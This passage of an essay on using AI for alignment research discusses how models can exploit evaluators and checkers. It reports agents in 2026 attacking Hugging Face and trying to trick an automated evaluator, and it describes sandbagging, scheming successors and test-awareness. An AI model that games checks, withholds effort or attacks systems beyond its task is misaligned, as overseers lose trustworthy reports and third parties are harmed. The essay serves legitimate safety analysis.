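Science has often recovered from poor expert judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't depend on such correction, because developers might release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. The best reply is that researchers can make the mistakes on weaker models first, where they do less damage. That should reveal failures that weak and strong models share, but it will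 miss any that appear only in more capable models.

### When the system aims at the check

AlphaEvolve exploited its scorers only by accident. A system doing alignment research might exploit its evaluators more systematically, even if it is not scheming.

Training alone can produce this effect. Suppose a system makes a hundred kinds of mistake, of which human reviewers can recognise 95. Training it to win the reviewers' approval might eliminate all 95. The research would then be much better, but human review would no longer give any warning of mistakes, because reviewers can't recognise the five kinds that remain.

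Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes reviewers would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, so a thousand copies reviewing each other's work are much less useful than a thousand independent reviewers.

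Recent agents have gone further and deliberately tried to get past a check. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. They found ways to cheat and tried to trick an automated evaluator into accepting the results, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026). They also divided up the work of learning how to exploit the evaluation system, and the attack became part of that research.

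This changes the false-acceptance calculation, which used a fixed 1% pass rate for bad candidates. A system that has learned the checker's weaknesses can submit only the bad candidates that the checker would pass. Adding a second checker helps much less if the system can study both.

Lean is unusually well protected against this, as long as people write the theorem's statement themselves or review it carefully. But a dishonest system could still withhold its best ideas, and no proof checker would detect that.

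For other work, people could use less capable models that they have better reason to trust, or models from different developers, to look for faults. OpenAI tested a related idea in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The researchers trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check. They also trained it to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the weaker model would learn to catch them. The resulting correct solutions were also easier for people to evaluate. But the researchers could teach the weaker model which solutions were wrong only because they already knew the right answers.

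In plans that use each generation of AI to assess the next, one mistake can also affect all later generations. If each handover had an independent 2% chance of an undetected serious error, ten handovers would have an 18% chance of at least one. Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies even if the first generation is honest, because an honest system could mistakenly approve a scheming successor.

### Does skill at checkable work carry over?

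The strongest reply to all these doubts is that AI systems might not need a reliable check on every task. People could train them on work that is easy to check and hope they become equally careful and honest on work that is hard to check. Human researchers do something like this when they practise on problems with known answers before attempting open ones.

There is some evidence for transfer from easy tasks to hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tested whether human supervision on easy problems could improve a model on problems too hard for people to supervise. The researchers trained a scoring model on the easier questions in a mathematics benchmark, then used it to choose or reward answers to the harder ones. This improved results on the harder questions without human supervision on them.

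But the hard questions had known answers, so the researchers could tell that the method worked. An experiment on transfer needs a way to measure success on the second task, so it can't directly show what happens when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers would have to predict how training generalises instead of measuring it. Citing Leike's writing from 2025, they report minimal progress so far on training models reliably for tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed.

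They also consider scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI. In a debate, for example, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges which made the better case. Other methods break a difficult question into parts that people can check. Neither approach handles correlated evidence well, because every part can be correct while the conclusion drawn from all of them is wrong.

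The mathematical results are at best indirect evidence that ability transfers from one kind of work to another. A general-purpose model refuted the unit distance conjecture, so broad training can evidently produce exceptional mathematical ability. It is less certain that ability also transfers in the other direction, from mathematics to fuzzy research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering but chose poor experiments, though they ran on weaker models than those that produced the autumn proofs.

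Researchers could learn more by repeating that kind of test with stronger models and many more questions. They could train a model only on tasks that a program can score, then give it unpublished research questions that experts have already spent months on. If its judgement improved along with its scores, transfer would be more plausible. But the test wouldn't show how good the model's judgement is on questions that experts can't answer, and a system whose goal was to appear trustworthy would have a reason to do well on the ones they can.
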